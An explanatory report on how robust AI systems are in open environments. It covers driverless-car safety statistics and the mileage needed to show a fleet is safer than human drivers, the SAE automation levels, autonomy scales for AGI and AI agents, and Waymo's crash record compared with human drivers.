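# How robust AI systems are in the open world: evidence from driverless cars, robots and AI agents

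## What open environments demand of an AI system, and how reliability is counted

Robustness means that an AI system keeps performing acceptably when conditions differ from those in which engineers built or tested it. It matters most when the system has to act outside the laboratory, among people, weather and traffic. Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had opened its service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, and that Baidu's Apollo Go runs in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. American regulators collect reports of the cars' crashes, which can be compared with decades of statistics on human drivers. Household robots and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on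 a computer) have a shorter and patchier record.

### Closed tasks and public streets

Chess is a closed task because its rules fix which pieces exist and how each may move. There are too many positions for anyone to examine them all, but none can contain more than thirty-two pieces. A fixed test set is closed in another way. Researchers might hold back ten thousand labelled photographs to test an image classifier. These usually come from the same collection as its training photographs, so a high score is evidence of how well the classifier handles similar photographs.

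A public street is an open environment, meaning that nobody can list in advance all the situations that could arise there. This limits what laboratory testing can do. *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), contrasts self-driving cars with curtain air bags. Engineers can define and recreate the conditions in which an air bag must work, so they test it indoors at a range of temperatures and in a range of impacts. Kalra and Paddock think self-driving cars need extensive testing on public roads because the conditions there are so diverse and unpredictable.

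Robustness always means robustness to a particular change. If a car was tested only on dry roads and still leaves enough braking distance in its first rainstorm, it is robust to rain, but we can't infer from this how it will perform in snow.

One common kind of change is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Jang (2026) gives an example in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a paper on how insurers might price cover for driverless cars. Driving software trained mostly on the surface streets of Phoenix may do worse in San Francisco, where intersections are denser. This can happen even if San Francisco has nothing unfamiliar in it. Both cities have traffic lights and cyclists, but in different proportions, and the software has had less practice with the things that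 are more common in San Francisco.

The long tail consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common, such as a mattress in the lane, an escaped horse, or a traffic light lying on the ground after a storm. To take invented numbers, if there are a thousand such kinds and a car meets each of them once in a million miles, it meets one of them every thousand miles, or about once a week for a busy taxi. Developers can write a test for the mattress once somebody has thought of it. Liu and colleagues distinguish such known scenarios from "unknown unsafe" events, which no tester has written down.

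The deployment gap is the difference between how a system performs in tests or demonstrations and how it performs in ordinary use. Suppose a car misjudges a left turn during a test, and a trained operator behind the wheel takes over and continues the drive without a crash. In ordinary use, the car could crash after the same mistake because nobody is in the driver's seat to take over.

### What an average leaves out

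Suppose that one junction in a thousand is unusual in some way, and that a car handles all the ordinary ones but fails at half of the unusual ones. Its average score is 99.95%. A second car that fails at one junction in two thousand, regardless of type, has the same score, so the score doesn't show that the first car's failures all happen at unusual junctions. An evaluator who followed the first car through 500 junctions would have about a 60% chance of seeing no unusual ones, and therefore no failures.

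Liu and colleagues argue against testing driverless cars mainly on the long tail of rare cases, citing a study in which over 90% of crashes occurred with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. But the share of crashes doesn't measure risk per mile, and ordinary conditions presumably make up nearly all of the driving. If unusual conditions made up 1% of the miles and produced 10% of the crashes, a mile in them would be eleven times as dangerous as an ordinary one. Testers therefore have reason to cover both ordinary and unusual conditions.

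Crash figures also leave out whatever the car did not attempt. Competent driving means getting people where they want to go in reasonable time, on whatever streets and in whatever weather they have, and a developer can trade some of that competence for safety. The company can keep its cars out of a difficult district or suspend service in heavy rain, which narrows the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. It can also have the car stop whenever the software is unsure, although a car that halts in a live lane may be neither competent nor safe. These choices may all be sensible, but they do not show up in a crash rate per mile, because a street the car never enters adds no crashes or miles. A low crash rate inside a chosen area is therefore good evidence of safety in that area but rather weak evidence about driving in general.

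### Reliability over a whole trip

A trip succeeds only if the car gets through every junction. If the chance of success at each junction is $p$, and failures are independent, the chance of getting through $k$ junctions is $p^k$. A car that succeeds at 99.9% of junctions has a $0.999^{20}$, or about 98%, chance of completing a 20-junction trip. At 99.99% per junction, the chance is about 99.8%.

A single passenger might not notice the difference, but a fleet that makes 10,000 such trips a day would have about 20 spoiled trips instead of about 200. Engineers therefore count reliability in nines, and each further nine means cutting the remaining failures by a factor of ten. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on driving AI until 2022, calls this process the "march of nines".

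The assumption that failures are independent often doesn't hold on real roads. Fog that makes a car fail at one junction will probably make it fail at the next. For the same average failure rate per junction, this clustering means that more trips have no failures, but the affected trips have more of them. Cars in one fleet also tend to run the same software, so a single fog bank can make many of them fail in the same hour.

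### Miles without a death

A failure at a junction may only be a hesitation that annoys the driver behind. Deaths are far rarer than such failures. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2024 and a provisional 1.10 for 2025. The 2025 rate is about one death per 90 million miles. A new fleet could therefore drive a long way without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

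How far it must go before a clean record counts for much follows from a short calculation. Let the fleet's true rate be $r$ deaths per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles with no death is $(1-r)^n$, which for a very small $r$ is almost exactly $e^{-rn}$. Now look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad rn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

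If no events occur in $n$ miles, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about $3/n$ per mile, a result known as the rule of three. The bound is the highest rate consistent with the record at that level of confidence, not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be far lower.

The rule is familiar in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates the first medical discussion of it to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to apply it when reading reports of operations with no complications. After 100 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can rule out a disaster rate above 3%, but not a lower one.

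For a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, $3/n$ must be no greater than $1.2/100{,}000{,}000$, so the fleet needs at least 250 million miles without a death. A lower human rate requires more miles, about 273 million at the 2025 rate of 1.10. *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (Fox 32 Chicago, 2026) reports an NHTSA rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, which would require 294 million, though in recent years the first six months have had lower rates than the full year. The rate varies more between states than between these years. NHTSA's 2025 estimates are 0.47 for Rhode Island and 1.59 for New Mexico, so a fleet would need about 640 million miles without a death to match Rhode Island's drivers and about 190 million to match New Mexico's. A fair comparison therefore depends on the human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

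Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driving in 2016, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their formula was $n = \ln(1-C)/\ln(R)$, where $n$ is the number of miles needed, $C$ is the confidence level and $R$ is the chance of completing one mile without a failure. This is the same calculation as above without the rounding to 3. It gives 275 million miles (2.996 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 274.8 million). They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Fleets are now larger than that. Jang cites Waymo's own count of 170.7 million rider-only miles (its term for miles with no human driver in the car) by the end of 2025, and 200 million by February 2026.

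Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for fleets that have had failures. The required distance rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to about 435 million with one and about 578 million with two.

Even then, this would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a fleet's rate to within 20%, and how many to have an 80% chance of detecting that the fleet is 20% better than human drivers, if it really is. The table shows all three answers at 95% confidence.

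| What the record has to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

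Injuries and crashes are common enough that a fleet can drive the miles needed to answer these questions. For deaths, the required mileage soon becomes impractical because it grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. Confirming a 5% improvement over human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that models of this kind, from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, use the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution. It hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles either, because a fleet 20% safer than people would still have about 99 deaths over that distance, and Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only above 30 events. The objection matters when the fleet is much safer than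 people. For an 80% improvement, their formula gives about 177 million miles, over which such a fleet would be expected to have less than half a death. That distance is too short, because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Such cases require an exact method for small counts, and the 2020 paper proposes one for records of zero to ten fatal crashes.

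All of these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver, but Jang points out that each software release can change the risk abruptly. To an insurer, the Waymo systems of mid-2023 and mid-2024 are therefore different risks. If a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death, spread evenly over five releases, each release has only 50 million miles. The rule of three can then only put each release's rate below 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is five times the human figure.

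Discarding the older miles altogether would be too strict, since a new release presumably keeps much of the old one. Jang proposes a statistical model that bases the estimate for each release and city partly on evidence from the others. When applied to Waymo's reports of crashes of every kind in four US metropolitan areas, over about 116 million miles, the model gave each city's own record a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46 and took the rest from the pooled average. A city's own record would get far less weight in an estimate for deaths.

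Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation. Liu and colleagues offer a recent example, a test in two parts. The first part resembles a driving-licence test, with set scenarios such as another car cutting in. The second puts the driving software into simulated traffic modelled on recorded human driving, but makes dangerous moments more frequent than in real life. If the simulator makes a reckless cut-in a thousand times more common, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This technique, which statisticians call importance sampling, keeps the overall estimate unbiased while requiring far fewer simulated miles.

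However, the estimate is unbiased only with respect to the simulated traffic, so it can be no better than the traffic model. Liu and colleagues expect the method to expose failures that nobody had scripted, and it may well do so, since ordinary cars and pedestrians can combine in ways no tester would think of. But reweighting cannot produce a hazard that the traffic model doesn't contain, such as an escaped horse.

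## What the levels of driving automation grade, and what they leave out

The best-known scale for driverless cars, the six levels of driving automation, describes how much of the driving a person still has to do. It doesn't measure how often a car fails, as crash rates do. The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, many of them from the car and aircraft industries, first issued J3016 in 2014. The April 2021 edition, which it drafted with the standards body ISO, appears to be the latest.

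### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

A system's level depends on how it shares the dynamic driving task with a person. This task is the real-time work of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, signalling, planning manoeuvres, watching the road and responding to what happens there. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time. Watching and responding together are called "object and event detection and response". A system can hold its lane and keep its distance for hours and still be bad at detection and response, for example if it misses a ladder that falls off the truck ahead.

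Fallback is the response when a driving system fails or leaves its ODD, and either a person or the system may carry it out. A person who takes over may keep driving, but a system that performs its own fallback must bring the car to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot safely continue. Ideally the car parks on the shoulder with its hazard lights on, but under J3016 a stop in the lane can also count.

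| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Limited to an ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person on call | Yes |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Yes |
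| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | No |

At Level 0 the driver does everything. A car with automatic emergency braking can still be Level 0, because the braking acts only for a moment. So can a car with ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed without responding to the car in front. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, as adaptive cruise control does to keep a gap behind the car ahead. The driver does the rest and supervises the system. At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed at the same time, but it recognises only some of the events on the road, so the driver has to watch throughout and take over when necessary, with or without a warning.

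Barbara Wendling, who chaired the drafting committee, said in an interview about the new edition that the drafters wanted "a very bright line" between Levels 2 and 3 (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021). From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is switched on, and the person in the driver's seat may look away. At Level 3, that person must still be ready to take over when the system prompts them, for example at a crash scene it can't get past. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. Wendling said a Level 3 car has to deal with every emergency by itself, because it makes no sense to hand over in the middle of one, and that German law already reflects this.

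At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, and anyone in the car is a passenger. A Level 4 motorway system might still prompt the person at the wheel to resume driving at the exit, but if that person is asleep, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition on its own. Level 5 divides the work in the same way but isn't limited to an operational design domain (ODD).

### Three products on the scale

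Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive a car through a city, but it is a Level 2 system. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*, a Polish news report, explains that the driver must watch the road and step in when there is danger, even if the car gives no sign of trouble. The driver, not Tesla, is liable after a crash. Auto.cz's *Samočinně po městě už letos, slibuje Mercedes-Benz* (2026) says the system falls short of Level 3 because it requires constant attention, and reports that the Netherlands and Lithuania were the only EU countries that had approved it nationwide. Tesla's taxis without a monitor on board are a separate case.

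BMW's Personal Pilot L3 is a Level 3 system for traffic jams. According to DonanımHaber's *Mercedes'in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*, the system takes full control on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and the driver may read email but must be ready to take over. Mercedes had a similar product, Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in May 2022.

Both companies are retreating from Level 3. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its system from this year's facelifted 7 Series. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the facelifted Mercedes S-Class and EQS have arrived without Drive Pilot. Mercedes says it is working on a new Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h but has given no date. The international rule for such systems, UN Regulation 157, already allows that speed.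 But each country has to write the rule into its own law first, and S&P Global names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have.

Waymo's taxis fit one of J3016's examples of Level 4, a car sent out without a driver to carry customers inside a fixed area. Nobody on board watches the road or takes over. People elsewhere may advise the car without affecting its level, as long as they don't drive it or have to be ready to. The service isn't Level 5, however well the cars drive, because it is limited to a fixed area.

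### Intended roles and actual skill

The manufacturer assigns a system's level according to the role for which it designed the system. SAE International states that no complete set of tests could conclusively establish the level, and poor performance doesn't automatically change it. A Level 3 car is still Level 3 if the person who must be ready to take over falls asleep. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel to correct its mistakes. Even a Level 5 system would keep its level after encountering a road it couldn't handle.

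*Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, Engadget's report of a test drive in California, describes a Mercedes GLS with hands-free motorway assistance that failed to detect a car coming up fast in the left lane and began to move into its path. The reviewer had to grab the wheel. At Level 2 the driver is there to catch such mistakes, and the system would be Level 2 whether it made them once a day or once in ten years.

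The levels don't indicate technical difficulty either. SAE International notes that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. Barriers keep everyone else out, so the shuttles face very few kinds of situation. A Level 3 system on open roads has to handle mixed traffic and bad weather, which is much harder. Similarly, a slow shuttle that runs up and down one quiet street and stops whenever anything is in front of it could qualify as Level 4 with much less driving skill than a Level 2 system needs to get around a whole country. But the shuttle must be able to notice its own failures and stop safely without help, which a Level 2 system doesn't have to do. J3016 treats driving and this fallback as distinct functions, and a system may be good at one and bad at the other.

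For this reason the drafters call the levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers name categories and Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 2. Mercedes, for example, went down a level when it replaced Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, with one that handles a wider range of situations. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, describes the American version of Drive Pilot as confined to certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. Its replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is Level 2 and also handles city streets, including junctions, turns and traffic lights.

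Mercedes had commercial reasons for its decision, which is therefore better evidence about what customers will pay for than about how well the software drives. S&P Global puts the price of a Level 3 package at €6,000 to €7,000 and mentions weak demand, and Jacobs adds that Mercedes had ended its contract with the supplier of a key sensor. Mercedes may also have been unwilling to trust its software alone beyond slow traffic on a sunny day, since manufacturers are liable for crashes from Level 3 upwards.

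The level also leaves out how often a system has to stop and wait for help. Suppose one Level 4 fleet has to do this every 50 miles and another every 50,000 miles. Both are Level 4, because the cars stop by themselves and no passenger has to drive. To judge how robust the fleets are, we also need to know the conditions in which the cars operate and how often they fail. J3016 covers the conditions in its "usage specification", which combines a level with an ODD. It says that an accurate description of any system at Levels 1 to 4 requires both, but it does not include the failure rate.

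### Why only Level 5 has no ODD

The drafters acknowledge that the division of roles and the driving conditions are independent, and say they combined them in one scale for simplicity. But Levels 0 to 4 sort systems by role alone. A Level 4 system may have any operational design domain (ODD), from a single car park to most of a continent. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the driving conditions. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in any road conditions, where a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. SAE added Level 5 to the scheme it had largely adopted from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute.

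A Level 5 car may still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, on a flooded road or on glare ice, because a person couldn't drive in those conditions either. Its maker may also restrict it to the United States for legal or business reasons, as long as the technology would work elsewhere.

Only Level 5 amounts to a claim about open environments in general. A company can exclude whatever it hasn't prepared for at Level 4, but at Level 5 it has to claim that its system can handle situations nobody has listed, as long as an ordinary driver could. The standard includes no test of such claims, and this omission matters most at Level 5.

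J3016 also advises against the word "autonomous". In robotics and AI research, the word describes a system with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People now use it for automated cars of every kind, which obscures whether a car depends on outside help, for example to get data. J3016 would call a car that depends on such help "cooperative". The distinction matters for robustness because a car that relies on a data connection may fail when the connection does. The word is also ambiguous, since some people reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to all levels, and some American state laws use it for roughly Level 3 and above. J3016 adds that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands.

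### Criticisms, replies and an alternative

Much of the argument over J3016 is about Level 2, which now covers very different products. Some only keep a car centred in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead on the motorway, while others drive across a city. Carmakers have invented labels to distinguish them, and Mercedes classifies MB.Drive Assist Pro as "Level 2++". Wendling rejected such labels in the SAE International interview, saying "There is no such thing as Level 2-Plus". She argued that the driver either has to keep watching or doesn't, and that a system that does all the driving but sometimes makes mistakes still needs a driver who watches.

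This is hard to dispute as a point about roles, but it leaves a buyer with no standard term for the range of road situations a Level 2 system can handle. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a history of the standard, also mentions that hybrid systems have been hard to fit into it.

Critics also complain that the scale confuses the public. Wendling answered that J3016 is an engineering standard and not really meant for the public, although SAE publishes a simplified chart. She admitted that the committee had tried and failed to find a picture that correctly shows watching and responding. This gap is awkward because that part of driving separates Level 2 from Level 3. She also replied more generally that the levels are a convention, which "could be other than it is", and that without them critics would have no common language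 for disagreeing.

Another concern is that companies grade their own systems. Wendling answered that a company selling a Level 2 system as Level 3 risks serious liability, and that its competitors will probably expose it. This addresses overclaiming, but a company may also prefer to keep even a very capable system at Level 2, because the manufacturer becomes liable at Level 3. Under J3016, this is not an error if the company designs the system for a supervising driver and tells the driver to supervise. A Level 2 label therefore doesn't limit how well a system can drive.

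In 2023 Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed replacing the numbers for consumer cars with four descriptions: eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off, and no driver. These tell buyers more directly what they have to do, and they separate hands-on from hands-off systems, which J3016 can group together in Level 2. But they still describe a person's role, so a good eyes-off system and a bad one would have the same label, as they would under J3016.

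### From driving to general intelligence

In "Levels of AGI", a paper from Google DeepMind, Morris and colleagues (2023) used the SAE driving levels as a model for AI as a whole. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term usually means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Morris and colleagues thought that a set of levels would make discussions of AGI clearer, as the SAE levels had done for driving. Unlike the SAE levels, their scheme grades performance, generality and autonomy separately.

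Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "exceptional" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Above the emerging level, systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is measured against fluent writers of English.

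The scheme grades generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, only as narrow or general. To be a "competent AGI", a system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Physical tasks add to a system's generality but are not required. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar models as "emerging AGI", but those models are now long out of date.

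They also apply the scheme to cars, and write that a Level 5 self-driving car would probably be an exceptional or superhuman *narrow* AI. Even a car at the top of the SAE scale, able to drive anywhere a person can, would count as narrow because driving is one kind of task. They also suggest comparing such a car with a human driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

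Autonomy has its own scale, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an independent agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users may choose a lower one. Even if Level 5 cars were common, people might still want ordinary cars for driving lessons or for weather that makes the sensors unreliable.

Unlike J3016, the performance scale is meant to rest on measurement, but Morris and colleagues do not supply the tests or specify which tasks should count and how many a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI against a list of criteria, rates the framework highly for treating generality explicitly and for stating autonomy's role. It gives only partial credit for the link between percentiles and levels, which needs further specification, and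 for revision, because the framework has no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents "Levels of AGI" as a first step and proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that existing tests cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Morris and colleagues' choice to define AGI by potential rather than deployment is hard to square with the experience of driving automation. Under their definition, a system that has demonstrated the required abilities counts even if nobody uses it. They reasonably point out that law, ethics and social acceptance can delay deployment for reasons unrelated to ability. They also accept that performance in use may be lower. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice,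 because most people can't write prompts that bring out its best work. In an open environment, though, potential is difficult to demonstrate without something close to deployment. Kalra and Paddock wanted extensive testing on public roads for much the same reason.

The other is their view of the failures that testers don't find. They want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, and they suggest that once a system passes most of it, any remaining failures are so unusual that they hardly matter in practice. The long tail is a reason to doubt this, since failures that are individually rare can still be common in total. New tasks will help if they resemble what the system encounters in use, but a system could pass "most" tasks and still have this long tail of failures.

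The two-grade scale for generality has also drawn criticism. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that it makes generality a matter of yes or no. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes five levels instead, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. On such a scale, a household robot that can cook and clean could rank above one that only cleans, even if both are far from general.

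### How much an agent leaves to its user

The question of roles also arises with AI agents, because a person can hand over more or less of a job to them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The essay's five levels are named after what the user does. The table sets them beside the autonomy levels from "Levels of AGI", which are named after what the AI does. "Consultant" and "collaborator" appear in both columns, but they refer to the user in the essay's levels and to the AI in those from "Levels of AGI".

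| Level | Role of the AI in Morris and colleagues | Role of the user in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No such level |
| 1 | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Agent | Observer |

The essay follows one agent, with the same model and tools, as it helps to research the use of generative AI in the United States with the user in five different roles. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of the agent's share. A consultant gives preferences and feedback when the agent asks for them, but the agent plans and carries out the project. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs permission, for instance to log in to a database. An observer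 can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

In J3016's terms, the agent with an approver is rather like a Level 3 car. Each does the whole job until it meets something it can't handle, and then a person has to step in. The handover is usually easier for the agent because it can often wait until the next morning for an answer, whereas a car on a motorway may have only seconds.

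Developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, so it may not match the agent's capability. They may require a highly capable agent to ask before every action, or let a simple one run unsupervised on an easy job. The essay proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given setting, and it outlines a test, called an assisted evaluation, to support this certification. The testers set a success rate that the agent has to reach, then let it try the tasks alone. If it reaches the target, it is at Level 5. If not, they repeat the tasks with more and more help, starting with simple approvals, until it succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

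This test doesn't quite measure what the essay defines, because the result depends on the agent's reliability as well as on the role its developers had in mind. Suppose an agent working alone completes 90% of the tasks. The same design is a Level 5 agent if the target is 80%, but a lower-level one if the target is 95%. Including reliability may make the test more useful for judging robustness, since it supplies some of the information that a J3016 level leaves out.

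*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) relies even more on measurement, with numerical thresholds for each level from AAI-0 to AAI-4. AAI-0 is for fixed automation that does well on scripted work but fails when conditions change even slightly. AAI-1 is for agents built on language models, and its requirements include using at least three tools and succeeding at least 60% of the time under "mild shift". At AAI-2, a system must also keep improving for at least seven days in a row in at least one domain.

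The condition about shift tests robustness directly, which neither J3016 nor the Knight Institute's levels do. A 60% threshold is very low compared with driving, where even a 99.9% success rate at each junction leaves a large fleet with many spoiled trips. The figure also means little unless the testers say what they changed, because an agent that copes with a redesigned website may still fail when a supplier sends it the wrong invoice.

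## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

The strongest evidence that a driverless system can work in open traffic comes from Waymo's taxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo estimates that the taxis had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a rate 82% lower. These were the latest figures on the page as of late November 2026.

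| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The reduction in injury crashes has held steady as Waymo's fleet has grown. Waymo's previous data release, which covered 220.6 million miles through March 2026, also showed 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Waymo's cars drove another 50.7 million miles in the next three months. The difference between the two releases suggests they were in about 27 injury crashes over those miles, compared with about 160 expected at the human benchmark rate.

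The figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about 3, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. With a count of 3, the exact 95% interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count could also rise in later releases, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only when a police report confirms the severity, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

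### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Many of these crashes are trivial. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers seldom report such minor contact, so comparing all recorded crashes would make Waymo's taxis look much worse than they are. Waymo therefore compares crashes by outcome, such as an injury or a deployed airbag, because crashes with these outcomes are more likely to appear in both sets of records.

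Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where it says its own mileage is still limited.

It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the human total includes both cars' mileage. When a Waymo car collides with someone else's car, Waymo's total includes only the Waymo car's mileage. Human drivers in the US had 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, but only 1.9 crashes. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would make its taxis look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

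The injury benchmark also needs a correction for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Correcting for this raises the benchmark from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 74% to 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and its reductions there are just as large.

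Finally, Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive within each city. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and split their miles equally between the two, for an average of 4. If Waymo's cars drive 80% of their miles downtown, the fair benchmark is $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 2 = 5.2$.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so its total includes a crash in which another driver runs into a Waymo taxi waiting at a red light. But it counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car while it was in traffic. If a taxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide as they swerve around it, the crash isn't counted. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, so the comparison is consistent, but it would not reveal whether a fleet often caused such crashes.

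*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 56.7 million miles. Waymo conducted the study, which passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Reviewers can check the reasoning and the statistics, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to remove from the driverless record the crashes that a human driver wouldn't have reported, rather than estimate how many human crashes go unreported. Their July preprint, *Rise of the machines*, is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

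Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. They dropped 239 of these because they happened off public roads, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving, and another two because their descriptions were incomplete. The three researchers read the company's account of each of the remaining 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They ignored the cost of damaged sensors, which can make a light knock expensive. At least two of them had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

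Only 159 crashes met this test, including those the researchers marked "maybe". Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

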